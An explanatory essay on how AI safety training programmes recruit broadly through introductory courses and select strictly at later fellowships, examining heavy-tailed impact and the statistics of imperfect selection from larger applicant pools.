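# Broad Intake and Selective Later Stages in AI Safety Training Programmes

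## What does it mean to recruit broadly and select strictly later?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. It is still small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time on the gravest risks in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Much of that growth came from organisations that recruit and train newcomers. Their programmes start with free introductory courses that have taken in thousands of people and end with full-time research fellowships that reject most applicants.

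People who run these programmes often describe them as a funnel, in which many enter and fewer remain after each stage. The first stage is a broad intake, with a low bar or wide outreach, to reach people a narrow search would miss. Critics of rapid growth fear quality dilution, a fall in the field's average skill, judgement or shared aims as it takes in more people. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, a post from the fellowship programme MATS, lists their complaints: too many aspiring researchers for the available jobs, recruits who end up making AI more capable instead of safer, and an influx of naive or overly deferential views. Defenders of the design answer that the strict stages at the end deal with these problems.

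### From a free course to a research job

A newcomer usually begins with a short course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses, recommends its 25-hour AGI Strategy course as the first step and opens it to people of all backgrounds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.) Groups of about eight do the reading and discuss it with a facilitator, over five days or five weeks. BlueDot asks applicants to its technical course for a basic grasp of how developers train language models. Both courses take applications and BlueDot rejects some people, so even this stage is lightly selective.

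*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) sorts the next steps by how hard they are to enter. Bootcamps come first and teach skills. ARENA lasts a month and covers deep learning, transformers (the network design behind language models) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally). ML4Good lasts about a week and is less demanding. Anyone can work through ARENA's materials at home without being admitted. Part-time projects come after the bootcamps and are unpaid and online. Participants work in a small team under a senior researcher for about three months, often alongside a job. SPAR is the largest of these programmes and AI Safety Camp is the oldest.

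The last step before employment is a full-time, paid fellowship, usually on site, such as MATS, Pivotal or the Anthropic Fellows Program. The *Roadmap* treats these fellowships as effectively research jobs, and considers a fellow with strong results ready for a job at a safety lab.

Each level requires evidence that applicants can get from an earlier one. Many fellowship mentors assume that their fellows know the ARENA material. The *Roadmap* estimates from anecdote that the median entrant to a top fellowship has one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent, and it recommends doing several part-time projects in a row to get one. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* similarly says that people with no experience have little chance at MATS and that organisers should point them to BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first.

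### How the sequence arose

The courses came out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls that he intended to continue his own research when he started the AI Safety Fundamentals courses in 2021, but demand grew so sharply that the courses took up his time instead. In August 2022 he and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact to run them. *Announcing BlueDot Impact* argued for the courses on the grounds that people who study the material together over a sustained period, and explore the careers open to them, are more likely to enter the field. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026, across AI and biosecurity.

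*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes an early link between the courses and research mentoring. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to mentor more people than he could manage alone. He took 14 people from the Fundamentals course, while SERI, a Stanford initiative on existential risks, handled the interviews and logistics. The participants worked through shared readings for a few months, summarised and extended an existing piece of research, and then attempted an open problem. Partway through, Hubinger cut the group in half and doubled the length of his weekly meeting with each remaining person.

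MATS, formerly SERI MATS, applies the same principle with many mentors. 80,000 Hours traces it to a part-time project run by Stanford students. By 2023 MATS required fellows to have background knowledge at the level of the Fundamentals course, so this first stage had become preparation for the later one. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that the programme had about 120 places and about 100 mentors in summer 2026. Kairos and Constellation, two other field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships across the field will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026.

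### Funnels inside a programme and across programmes

Some funnels lie within a single organisation. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts applicants at each step of one admissions round. In the Apart Fellowship's funnel, each stage consists of work. Entrants do a three-day hackathon, some continue to a studio of four to six weeks, and some of those continue to a fellowship of four to six months. BlueDot now has its own later stages too, such as the eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco that BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises.

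No single organisation runs the larger funnel from first course to first job. People rejected by one programme can still apply to others, and some try again. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS in summer 2026, 569 said they had applied before. People also don't have to take the levels in order.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine late-stage fellowships in research, policy and journalism. Only 80 of them (12.4 per cent) had done another fellowship beforehand. At MATS, 33 of 218 (15.1 per cent) had. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, in either direction, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. These numbers are small if people are supposed to progress from one programme to the next, but they are probably undercounts. The data come from LinkedIn, where people are less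 likely to list less competitive programmes, and a fellow whose only earlier programme was a five-day BlueDot course may well not have been counted as having done a fellowship.

Figures for how many participants move into jobs look better but are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, about one in seven, now hold full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot Impact advertises a higher figure, 25 per cent of graduates within six months, but for the looser category of "impactful roles". At MATS, which comes later in the sequence, between 50 and over 80 per cent of responding alumni in each cohort say they work at an AI safety organisation, though MATS warns that engaged alumni are more likely to respond. None of these figures distinguishes people whom a programme brought into the field from those who would have entered it anyway.

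Many people also entered the field by other routes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which asked 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, two per cent named SERI MATS, and two per cent named the online Fundamentals course. Coefficient Giving gathered its respondents ad hoc, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were new, so they are weak evidence about the present. They do show that student societies provided a broad intake before the courses were large. Individual routes also varied. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on a personal grant during his PhD, paused the PhD to do MATS, and then founded the evaluation company Apollo Research. Neel Nanda went through a student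 group, a careers call and three internships before Anthropic hired him.

One commenter on *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* objects that such diagrams leave out the most common route. The commenter says that most safety researchers do their early research with a professor on some other subject and then take a research master's or a PhD. If that is right, the fellowships select from a pool that universities have already filtered, and the open courses are only partly responsible for the researchers who emerge.

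### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom write out the whole argument. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* comes close in one sentence, which describes the organisation training thousands of people a year and placing "the highest-potential people" in jobs. The full argument needs five premises.

1. Impact is heavy-tailed: a small share of people accounts for a large share of what the field achieves.
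2. Nobody can reliably identify the best people before they have tried the work.
3. Later stages can identify them well enough.
4. Considering and rejecting everyone else costs little.
5. Scarce mentor time goes only to the people whom the later stages choose.

If all five hold, a narrow entrance loses some of the few people who matter most, while a wide one costs little and does not lower the standard of the people who end up doing research. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes a debate inside BlueDot that shows what is at stake. Should the policy be that everyone good can take the course, or that only good people take it? The first rule tolerates weak participants in order to avoid missing strong ones, and the second does the reverse. The five premises together would let the field have both, with the first rule at the courses and the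 second at the fellowships. (BlueDot had seldom faced the choice in practice, Jones adds, because a shortage of facilitators capped the number of places.)

The claim about heavy tails is common in the field, and 80,000 Hours makes it about talent in general. Jones has some evidence that promising people are hard to spot early. BlueDot rated applicants to its March 2024 alignment course, and he compared the ratings with participants' later performance. Of those rated "strong yes", 14 per cent submitted a high-quality final project, against 12 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Attendance did not differ significantly either. Facilitators singled out 11 per cent of the "strong yes" group as especially promising and 5 per cent of the rest (p = 0.04), so the ratings did have some predictive value. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded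 that BlueDot should probably have accepted them.

This support is weaker than it first appears, because the comparison covers only people BlueDot admitted. Leaving out the applications it rated worst removes much of the contrast that a good rating system would produce. A project is also an imperfect measure of promise. Some of the strongest participants held senior jobs and skipped the project because they were already doing similar work.

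The difficulty may also apply only to beginners. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that mid-career professionals have a body of work that anyone can inspect, so organisations can identify the people they want and approach them directly. Broad intake therefore does little to help find them.

The premise about low costs is open to doubt. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, a group that advised newcomers, said in the *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that assessing people is expensive and slow. He also said he knew of applicants to one fund who received no feedback and would not apply again. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, each fellowship rejects hundreds of applicants, and sometimes thousands.

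### Where the new information has to come from

The argument rests on two claims that are in tension, that the best people are hard to recognise when they first apply and that a fellowship can recognise them later. If the fellowship reads the same kinds of CV and essay as the course did, it is hard to see why it should do better.

Recruiting broadly and selecting strictly later assumes that an application alone predicts the quality of a person's eventual research poorly, but that the application combined with whatever anyone learns about that person afterwards predicts it well. Both can be true, but only if the later evidence contains information about research quality that the application lacks.

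A low acceptance rate doesn't help if selectors can't tell which applicants are strongest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship and 20 of them would become outstanding researchers. If the fellowship fills 50 places by lottery, it accepts only 5 per cent of applicants, but on average it gets just one of the 20, and its fellows are no better than the applicants as a whole.

The sequence does offer ways to produce B. A SPAR project can end in a paper, and a hackathon entry is a sample of work. The *Roadmap* says that such output counts for much more in later applications than a line on a CV. But the CV line counts too, and it may add no new information. A BlueDot certificate improves an applicant's chances elsewhere, according to the *Roadmap*, although it mainly records that BlueDot admitted them and that they finished. In Hepburn's example, someone who comes 53rd when there are 50 places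 misses the credential, looks weaker at the next level without it, and may fall further behind at each step. In that case B is largely a copy of A, and later selectors become more confident in the first guess without much new evidence.

Samples of work can also mislead. Hepburn warned against reading too much into how people do at AI Safety Camp, because they often join projects that were someone else's idea or were doomed, and a participant may be the only good person on the team.

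Watching someone do research for months is probably the best source of B, but it is slow. MATS wrote in 2023 that two months were sometimes too short to tell which of the researchers it had admitted were truly promising, which was one reason for its four-month extension. Close observation also takes mentor time, and when mentors do the selecting, some of that time goes to people they don't choose. Hubinger started with 14 participants and met each for half an hour a week, or seven hours in total. Half of those hours went to people he then dropped. He doubled the meeting time for those who remained, so he still spent seven hours a week.

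## Do heavy-tailed differences in impact favour recruiting broadly?

Advocates of wide recruitment often start from the premise that impact is heavy-tailed. 80,000 Hours infers from this that AI safety gains disproportionately when highly skilled people join. It also notes that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. As a result, the best candidate is often much better than the second best, and some posts stay empty.

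Coefficient Giving's argument doesn't depend on a heavy tail. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff, relies on what people in the field call the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. Whether this works depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded. Most of the post's evidence concerns persuasion. In the funder's 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents listed a programme or organisation the funder was supporting among their four main influences, though they knew who was running the survey. The post describes books, videos and other content as heavy-tailed because most of it reaches few people, but it doesn't make the same claim about recruits.

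80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier with BlueDot, which has a staff of seven. If BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in full-time safety roles about 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, the effect would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers.

This calculation counts careers, which can mislead if careers differ enormously in value. Suppose the best 100 of those 1,000 people would have joined without any course, and the courses made the difference for a tenth of the other 900, adding 90 careers. If the best 100 account for a third of what the whole group achieves, the courses are responsible for about 7 per cent of the total instead of 10. If the best 100 account for nine-tenths, that share falls to 1 per cent. The count could also understate the courses' effect. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people have good alternatives and may be easier to discourage,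 so a good introduction may matter more for them than for anyone else.

### How unequal is research output?

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence on how much people in the same line of work differ in what they achieve. They recommend asking what share of the total the top 1 per cent hold, rather than whether a distribution is heavy-tailed. If everyone achieved the same amount, that share would be 1 per cent.

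| Measure | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among scientists with roughly above-average counts | 51% | 26% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Papers in *Nature*, among scientists with credit for at least one whole paper | 38% | 14% |
| Career citations, physicists | 34% | 7.2% |
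| Papers written over a career, physicists | 24% | 4.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 16% (published as 31%) | 1.8% (published as 3.7%) |

The published figures for ordinary jobs look twice as high as they should be. Daniel and Todd report that a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as the median cook, and one at the 99.99th percentile 2.2 times as much. If the top 1 per cent of cooks each produce a little under twice the average, together they produce a little under 2 per cent of the total, so 3.7 per cent can't be right. Daniel and Todd do warn that they could have checked their spreadsheets more carefully. The mistake affects their conclusion that thin and heavy tails can be nearly the same in practice, which they infer by comparing 3.7 per cent for cooks with 4.0 per cent for scientists' papers. With the corrected figure, the most prolific physicists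 account for more than twice the share that the best cooks do.

None of these figures describes AI safety researchers or MATS alumni. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Coefficient Giving supplies a measured distribution for the field, so the premise rests on an analogy with other kinds of work. The choice of analogy matters a lot, because a handful of people account for nearly all the impact if AI safety research resembles founding a start-up, while the top 1 per cent account for about 7 per cent if it resembles a career in physics.

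The concentration also depends on who is counted. The physicists in the table had all published regularly over at least 20 years, so the figures leave out everyone who gave up. An introductory course also includes people who won't stay in research. Suppose only one participant in ten ever does any research, and those who do differ as much as the physicists. The top 1 per cent of participants would then be the top tenth of the researchers, and they would hold 34 per cent of the citations. Most of that concentration would come from the gap between participants who do research and those who don't.

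Researchers also dispute the shape of the distribution. Two researchers proposed in 2012 that individual job performance follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Spain, Credé and colleagues argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017) that this conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Daniel and Todd agree that the data seldom distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The difference matters most for extreme performers, whom recruiters hope to find.

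### Why a heavy tail may hold little at the top

One reason to expect heavy tails in research is that it needs many abilities at once. In a part of a 1957 paper that he labelled speculation, the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing depends on eight abilities multiplied together, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of the eight would then be about 26 times as productive.

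People sometimes go straight from "many factors multiply" to "the top 1 per cent matter enormously". A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post objected to this step. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, which mathematicians always class as heavy-tailed, but the top 1 per cent may still hold very little. For a log-normal distribution their share is

share of the top 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33),

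where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. When σ is 0.1, the share is 1.3 per cent, barely more than under perfect equality. It is 9 per cent when σ is 1 and 37 per cent when σ is 2.

The commenter's example multiplies two abilities, each distributed like IQ scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1 per cent of people then account for less than 2 per cent of the total. Matching the spread of the physicists' career citations, for which σ is about 0.87, would take about 34 independent factors of that kind. It would take fewer if the abilities were correlated, because someone strong in one would tend to be strong in the others.

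Other commenters questioned whether sales and citations measure the right thing. One argued that a bestselling author may be only slightly better than the others in a market where the winner takes most of the sales, and that citations work similarly, because everyone cites the same paper even if another is nearly as good. Another asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist who gets 1,000 times as many citations, when a slightly weaker scientist might have done nearly the same work. This matters for AI safety because a person's impact there depends on how much worse things would have gone without them. If a rival would have published the same result a month later, the person's contribution was to make it available a month earlier.

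### Differences that someone could have predicted

Even real differences in impact may not help recruiters, who can act only on what can be predicted. Lottery winnings, for example, are as heavy-tailed as anything in the table, but every ticket has the same chance of winning. Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish ex post performance, which is what people turn out to have achieved, from ex ante performance, which is the best prediction available beforehand of what they would achieve.

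Let Y be a person's eventual output and X whatever a selector can observe beforehand. The ex ante value of that person is E[Y | X], the average output of everyone with the same X. Now suppose output is ability times luck, Y = X × L, with ability observable and luck independent of it. Then

E[Y | X] = X × E[L].

Average luck is the same for everybody, so predicted impact has the same shape of distribution as ability. If ability follows a bell curve, so do the predictions, however extreme luck may be. Suppose one research project in a hundred succeeds, the rest achieve nothing, and a person's chance of success ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent depending on ability. About 1 per cent of people will then account for all the impact, even though the best candidate's expected impact was only one and a half times that of the worst.

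A correlation between a test and later success doesn't show that predictions are heavy-tailed, because the test might measure a factor that contributes little to the most extreme outcomes. Predictions become heavy-tailed if selectors can observe many of the factors that multiply together, or one trait that correlates with most of them. Daniel and Todd think this is common in complex work, but they say they base this view more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. The review made them slightly less confident that very heavy-tailed predictions are widespread.

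Their strongest evidence comes from science. Sinatra and colleagues (2016) analysed the careers of 2,887 physicists and treated the citations to each paper as the product of two numbers. One is an ability factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and the other is luck, drawn afresh for every paper. In the fitted model, a scientist at the 99th percentile has 2.9 times the median ability factor, while a paper at the 99th percentile has 9.4 times the median luck. These figures imply variances of about 0.21 for the logarithm of ability and 0.93 for the logarithm of luck. If someone has written n papers, the fraction of the variation in their average log citations that reflects ability is

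0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n).

This share is 18 per cent for one paper, 53 per cent for five and 82 per cent for twenty. So luck largely averages out over a career, and most of the difference between whole careers is real. But the *Roadmap* estimates that the median entrant to a top fellowship has about one first-author paper, and in this model the citations to a single paper depend mostly on luck.

Selectors can read the paper as well as count its citations. The physicists had also been through decades of selection, which probably narrowed the range of ability among them, so ability may explain more of the variation in a mixed pool of applicants. On the other hand, the "ability factor" is whatever stays constant about a scientist, which could include being at a famous university.

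The predictions are also slow and rough. Estimates from the first six years of a career help to identify future Nobel prizewinners, and they improve with more years of data. But the method counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on the first six years is not available until year sixteen. Even when the model uses a scientist's first twenty papers, its forecast of a standard citation index is wrong by more than two standard deviations for about 40 per cent of the most prolific scientists.

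In mathematics, a test taken at school already identifies some of the people in the tail. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has a maximum of 42, is associated with 4.5 per cent more citations in later academic work. A gap of 20 points therefore predicts about 2.4 times as many citations. A gold medallist is also about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the discipline's most prestigious award, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

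A Canadian scheme rated inventions for a fee, and many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating, so its ratings can be checked against the results of even the inventions it rated badly. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 per cent succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. One reader of the data remarked that the raters could pick out about the top 2 per cent but did little to separate the next 18 per cent. Fellowships can rarely check their selection this way, because the people they reject don't do the fellowship.

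80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, concludes that differences in expected performance, judged in advance, are heavy-tailed in some important fields, especially science, but less so than past results suggest. Todd advises employers in those fields to invest a lot in both advertising and selection, an approach similar to the design of AI safety training programmes. But Daniel and Todd also wrote that more targeted outreach would probably be better if people can identify the most impactful recruits in advance.

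### Ngo's case for targeting the best people

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who helped with BlueDot's early courses, used to feel that the people who took advanced AI seriously before most academics did had been lucky, and that entrepreneurs such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk kept getting lucky. He now thinks they were good. He has therefore lost interest in recruiting a lot of people and hoping that something comes of it, and instead tries to reach the very best people directly.

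He also says that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined very early. In his view, few people who need a softened message, or who need to see others join first, can think clearly about the subject, and clear thinking is the field's main shortage. If he is right, a broad and friendly introduction mostly attracts the people the field needs least.

The change of mind about luck matters because if success were all luck, selection would be pointless and recruiters could only add more people. But Ngo's case for targeting also requires that someone can recognise the best people before they have done the work that makes their skill obvious, and his examples are people whose success everybody can already see.

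Ngo's remarks about early entrants do suggest a test that recruiters could apply in advance: whether someone arrives at the problem without persuasion. Ngo himself is an exception, since he says he needed a lot of social proof. He attributes his later development to unusual exposure to world-class people and doubts that others can repeat it.

Joining early may also be weaker evidence of good judgement than Ngo thinks. One person who replied to him counted about a dozen people from a single college, all there between 2017 and 2020, who now work full-time in AI safety. Other colleges at the same university produced far fewer. It's much more likely that friends persuaded one another than that one college had so many more independent thinkers. Ngo also acknowledges that the founders of any school of thought tend to look brilliant to those inside it, because they know its ideas best. If so, part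 of the early entrants' advantage comes from being early.

Another reply, from the host of about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023, accepted that a small number of people make most of the intellectual progress but still defended broad communication. The host judged that only two of the 60 had a good grasp of the central ideas, but had identified those two by spending time with everyone, which weakens the apparent support for Ngo. They also argued that finding the best people is error-prone and takes a lot of resources, while spreading the ideas can take few.

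A third objection was that Ngo undervalues having many researchers. A large group of competent people may achieve more than a few brilliant ones on research whose results are easy to check, and such research could help to control the AI systems that later take on the harder problems. On this view, differences in impact may be heavy-tailed for new ideas but much less so for routine experiments, so a single recruitment policy won't suit both.

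### It depends when the best people become recognisable

An example separates the shape of the distribution from the question of whether organisers can recognise the strongest recruits. Imagine 1,000 potential recruits, of whom ten would each contribute 100 units of good research and the other 990 one unit each, so the top 1 per cent account for just over half the total. A fellowship fills its 50 places from an introductory course, which the organisers can run for 100 people or for all 1,000. The table gives the average output of the 50 fellows, assuming that organisers identify the strongest recruits perfectly once they can identify them at all.

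| When selectors can recognise the ten | Course for 100 people | Course for 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 100 | 100 |
| Only after the course | 149 | 1,040 |
| Before the course | 1,040 | 1,040 |

The tail is equally heavy in every row. If nobody can ever recognise the ten, a bigger course gains nothing, because the fellows are a random sample either way. If the organisers can recognise them in advance, they can invite all ten to the small course and save the cost of the large one. Breadth pays only in the middle row, where a course for 100 people chosen at random includes one of the ten on average and a course for everyone includes them all. (Selectors who make mistakes gain less than this from the larger pool.)

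Heavy tails therefore make recruitment mistakes more serious, but they don't determine whether recruitment should be broad or narrow. *My notes on searching for outliers* advises people in heavy-tailed situations to draw as many samples as possible and to use filters that track what they care about as closely as possible. In the top row of the table, no such filter exists, and more samples are useless. Some university group organisers argue for the middle row. They say that many people with a real chance of ending up in the tail don't belong to any obviously talented group, and that introductory programmes let facilitators find out who they are. Others add that people are most accurate when judging those who resemble them, in which case early filters would tend to miss unusual candidates.

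The example ignores the time it takes to find out who is good. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guesses that perhaps half the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already give the early stages lower priority. Someone replied that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year.

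AI safety probably has people in both the middle and bottom rows. Experienced researchers have a public record and olympiad medallists have a score, but recruiters have little evidence by which to judge others. The career histories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* include an example of each, although the staff member who collected them admits to some cherry-picking. Neel Nanda had attended a selective summer programme as a teenager and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, so a recruiter could have spotted him early. He still expected to go into finance and found AI safety weird and vague until a careers call with 80,000 Hours, among other things, changed his mind. His case supports targeting but counts against the idea that the best people need no persuading. Ryan Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and was rejected by two research organisations,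 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He then joined the MATS pilot, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. Targeted outreach based on those two organisations' judgement would have missed him.

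## How much does a larger applicant pool help when selection is imperfect?

The example of 1,000 recruits assumed that selectors either recognise the strongest people perfectly or can't recognise them at all. Real application forms, tests and interviews fall in between, so the gain from a larger pool depends on how accurate these methods are and on who the extra applicants are. Psychologists studying hiring worked out much of the mathematics in the 1930s and 1940s. Animal breeders, who also select using imperfect measurements, use the same formula.

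### The gain from choosing

Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations from the average. Selectors see only a score, also in standard deviations, whose correlation with ability is r, the predictive validity. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred (1991) illustrates different values of r with constructed data for 1,000 imaginary people. With r = 0.52, 79 per cent of those in the highest band of scores succeeded at the job, against 14 per cent in the lowest. With r = 0.19, the figures were 67 and 41 per cent.

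If the relationship between score and ability is a straight line, an applicant with score s has an expected ability of r × s. When r is 0.5, applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean are, on average, one standard deviation above the mean in ability. The rest of their high score comes from luck or from traits that don't matter for the work.

Now suppose there are places for a share p of the applicants. Selectors admit everyone above a cutoff z, which they set so that a fraction p of the bell curve lies above it. The average ability of the people they admit is then

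mean ability = r × i(p), where i(p) = φ(z)/p.

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, and i(p) is the average score of applicants above the cutoff. That average is 0.20 when a programme admits nine in ten applicants, 1.76 when it admits one in ten, 2.06 for one in twenty and 2.67 for one in a hundred.

The National Academies Press' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* credits the psychologist Hubert Brogden with a version with a third factor, how much workers' output varies. Hazel (1943) gives the same product for livestock, multiplying how strictly the breeder selects by how accurate the measurements are and how much the animals differ. Selection has no effect if any of the three factors is zero.

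A test with a low r can still be useful, as Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*. If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and an employer takes the best 30 per cent on a test with r = 0.5, 74 per cent of the recruits will be satisfactory. If the employer takes only the best 10 per cent, 84 per cent will be. Taylor and Russell objected to the view, common at the time, that such a test was only 13 per cent as good as a perfect one, because that figure describes how closely the test predicts each individual's performance, whereas an employer wants to know how good the chosen group will be. They put the r that employers and colleges usually obtained between 0.20 and 0.50.

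### Doubling the pool with equally good applicants

The inputs in this example are illustrative, not estimates for a real fellowship. A programme has 120 places and 1,200 applicants, and wider outreach brings in another 1,200 who are just as able. Impact is log-normal, and its logarithm is σ times ability, with σ = 1.5. The top 1 per cent of applicants then account for about 20 per cent of total impact, a heavier tail than that of physicists' career citations.

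Under these assumptions an applicant with score s has an expected impact of exp(rσs − r²σ²/2), in units of the average applicant's impact. Multiplying this by the bell curve of scores gives another bell curve, shifted to the right by rσ. The average impact of everyone above the cutoff is therefore

relative mean = Φ(rσ − z)/p.

| Validity (r) | Mean impact, 1,200 applicants | Mean impact, 2,400 applicants | Gain |
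| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.03 | 2.32 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.71 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5.27 | 7.68 | 46% |
| 1 | 5.86 | 8.85 | 51% |

Doubling the pool helps at ordinary levels of validity, but by much less than you would expect from the tail alone. For a given acceptance rate, r and σ enter the formula only as a product, so a thinner tail has the same effect as a less accurate test. If impact were only as unequal as the physicists' citations (σ of about 0.87), doubling the pool at r = 0.5 would raise the average by 14 per cent, the same as in the table's row for r = 0.3.

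Heavy tails also change what r means. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, defined a test's selective efficiency as the gain it brings over choosing at random, divided by the gain from perfect selection. He had shown earlier that this fraction equals r if the relationship is a straight line and scores and performance have distributions of the same shape. Neither condition holds when scores follow a bell curve and impact is log-normal. In the example, selectors with r = 0.5 capture 41 per cent of the possible gain from 1,200 applicants and 35 per cent from 2,400. Their average rises as the pool grows, but they fall further behind what perfect selectors would achieve. (The r in the table is the correlation with ability. The correlation between the same score and impact itself would be only about 0.26.)

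Adding applicants is an inefficient way to make up for less accurate selection. With r = 0.3, the fellowship would need about 10,600 applicants to match the average of 2.98 that selectors with r = 0.5 get from 1,200. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on machine-learning agents, derives a similar result for choosing the best of many candidates when their values follow a bell curve. In that case, the number of candidates a less accurate judge needs to match a more accurate one grows at least exponentially with the square of the ratio of the more accurate judge's validity to the less accurate judge's.

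Returns also diminish. At r = 0.5, a second doubling, to 4,800 applicants, adds 22 per cent to the average and a third adds 20 per cent, but each doubling requires twice as many new applicants as the last. Assessing the extra applicants also takes staff time. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studied a firm that rejected 95 per cent of candidates before interview and hired about one in ten of those it interviewed, or one in 200 applicants. The interviews took skilled employees away from other work. For a fellowship, reading 1,200 more applications at half an hour each would take 600 hours.

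Recruiting more applicants to one programme enlarges the field's pool only if it reaches people who would otherwise have done something outside AI safety. A similar problem arose when a researcher working for the US Department of Labor estimated that employers hiring through the public employment service would gain about $80 billion a year if the service used ability tests. *Evaluation of Economic Claims* gave $1.5 billion to $10 billion as a more plausible range, and warned that even this would not be a gain to the economy as a whole, because workers rejected by one employer go to work for another. If the extra 1,200 applicants would otherwise have joined another AI safety fellowship, part of the first programme's gain is likewise a loss to that fellowship.

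### When the newcomers are weaker

Assuming that newcomers are just as able is optimistic, since the people who already apply are likely to be the most interested and best prepared. If the added 1,200 instead average one standard deviation lower in ability, and the selectors apply one cutoff to everybody, mean impact at r = 0.5 falls from 2.98 to 2.69 times the original pool's average. At r = 0.9 it rises slightly, from 5.27 to 5.39.

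| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers who get places | 31 | 14 or 15 |
| Their average impact | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Average impact of the original applicants they displace | 2.10 | 2.38 |

The newcomers who get in at r = 0.5 are much better than the average newcomer but worse than the people they replace. A high score can reflect high ability or good luck, and luck is more often the explanation in a weaker group. At any given score, a newcomer's expected ability is 1 − r² standard deviations lower than an original applicant's. When r is 0.5, the gap is 0.75 standard deviations, and a newcomer has about a third as much impact as an original applicant with the same score. When r is 0.9, the gap is 0.19 standard deviations, and a newcomer has about three-quarters as much impact.

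The selectors would not notice any of this, because the average score of their fellows rises in both cases. They would also see the acceptance rate halve.

In the fellowship example at r = 0.5, newcomers start to lower the average once they are about 0.4 standard deviations weaker than the original pool. A gap of one standard deviation lowers it by nearly as much as any gap can. At two standard deviations, fewer newcomers pass and the average recovers to 2.81. Newcomers who are somewhat weaker than the existing applicants are therefore more likely to lower the standard than those who are far weaker. *A missed opportunity?* (2026) takes a similar approach to hiring. It simulates progressively weaker pools of female candidates to find how weak the pool would have to be for the last woman hired to be no better than the last man.

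The result also depends on the number of places staying fixed. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) distinguishes an evaluator with limited capacity from one who applies a fixed standard. If the fellowship kept its old cutoff and admitted everyone above it, it would take on about 45 of the weaker newcomers, for a total of 165 fellows. Mean impact would fall further, to 2.41, but total impact would rise by about 11 per cent because nobody would lose a place. Someone worried about quality dilution would consider this a failure, even though it would be a success judged only by total impact, at least if the additional places cost little.

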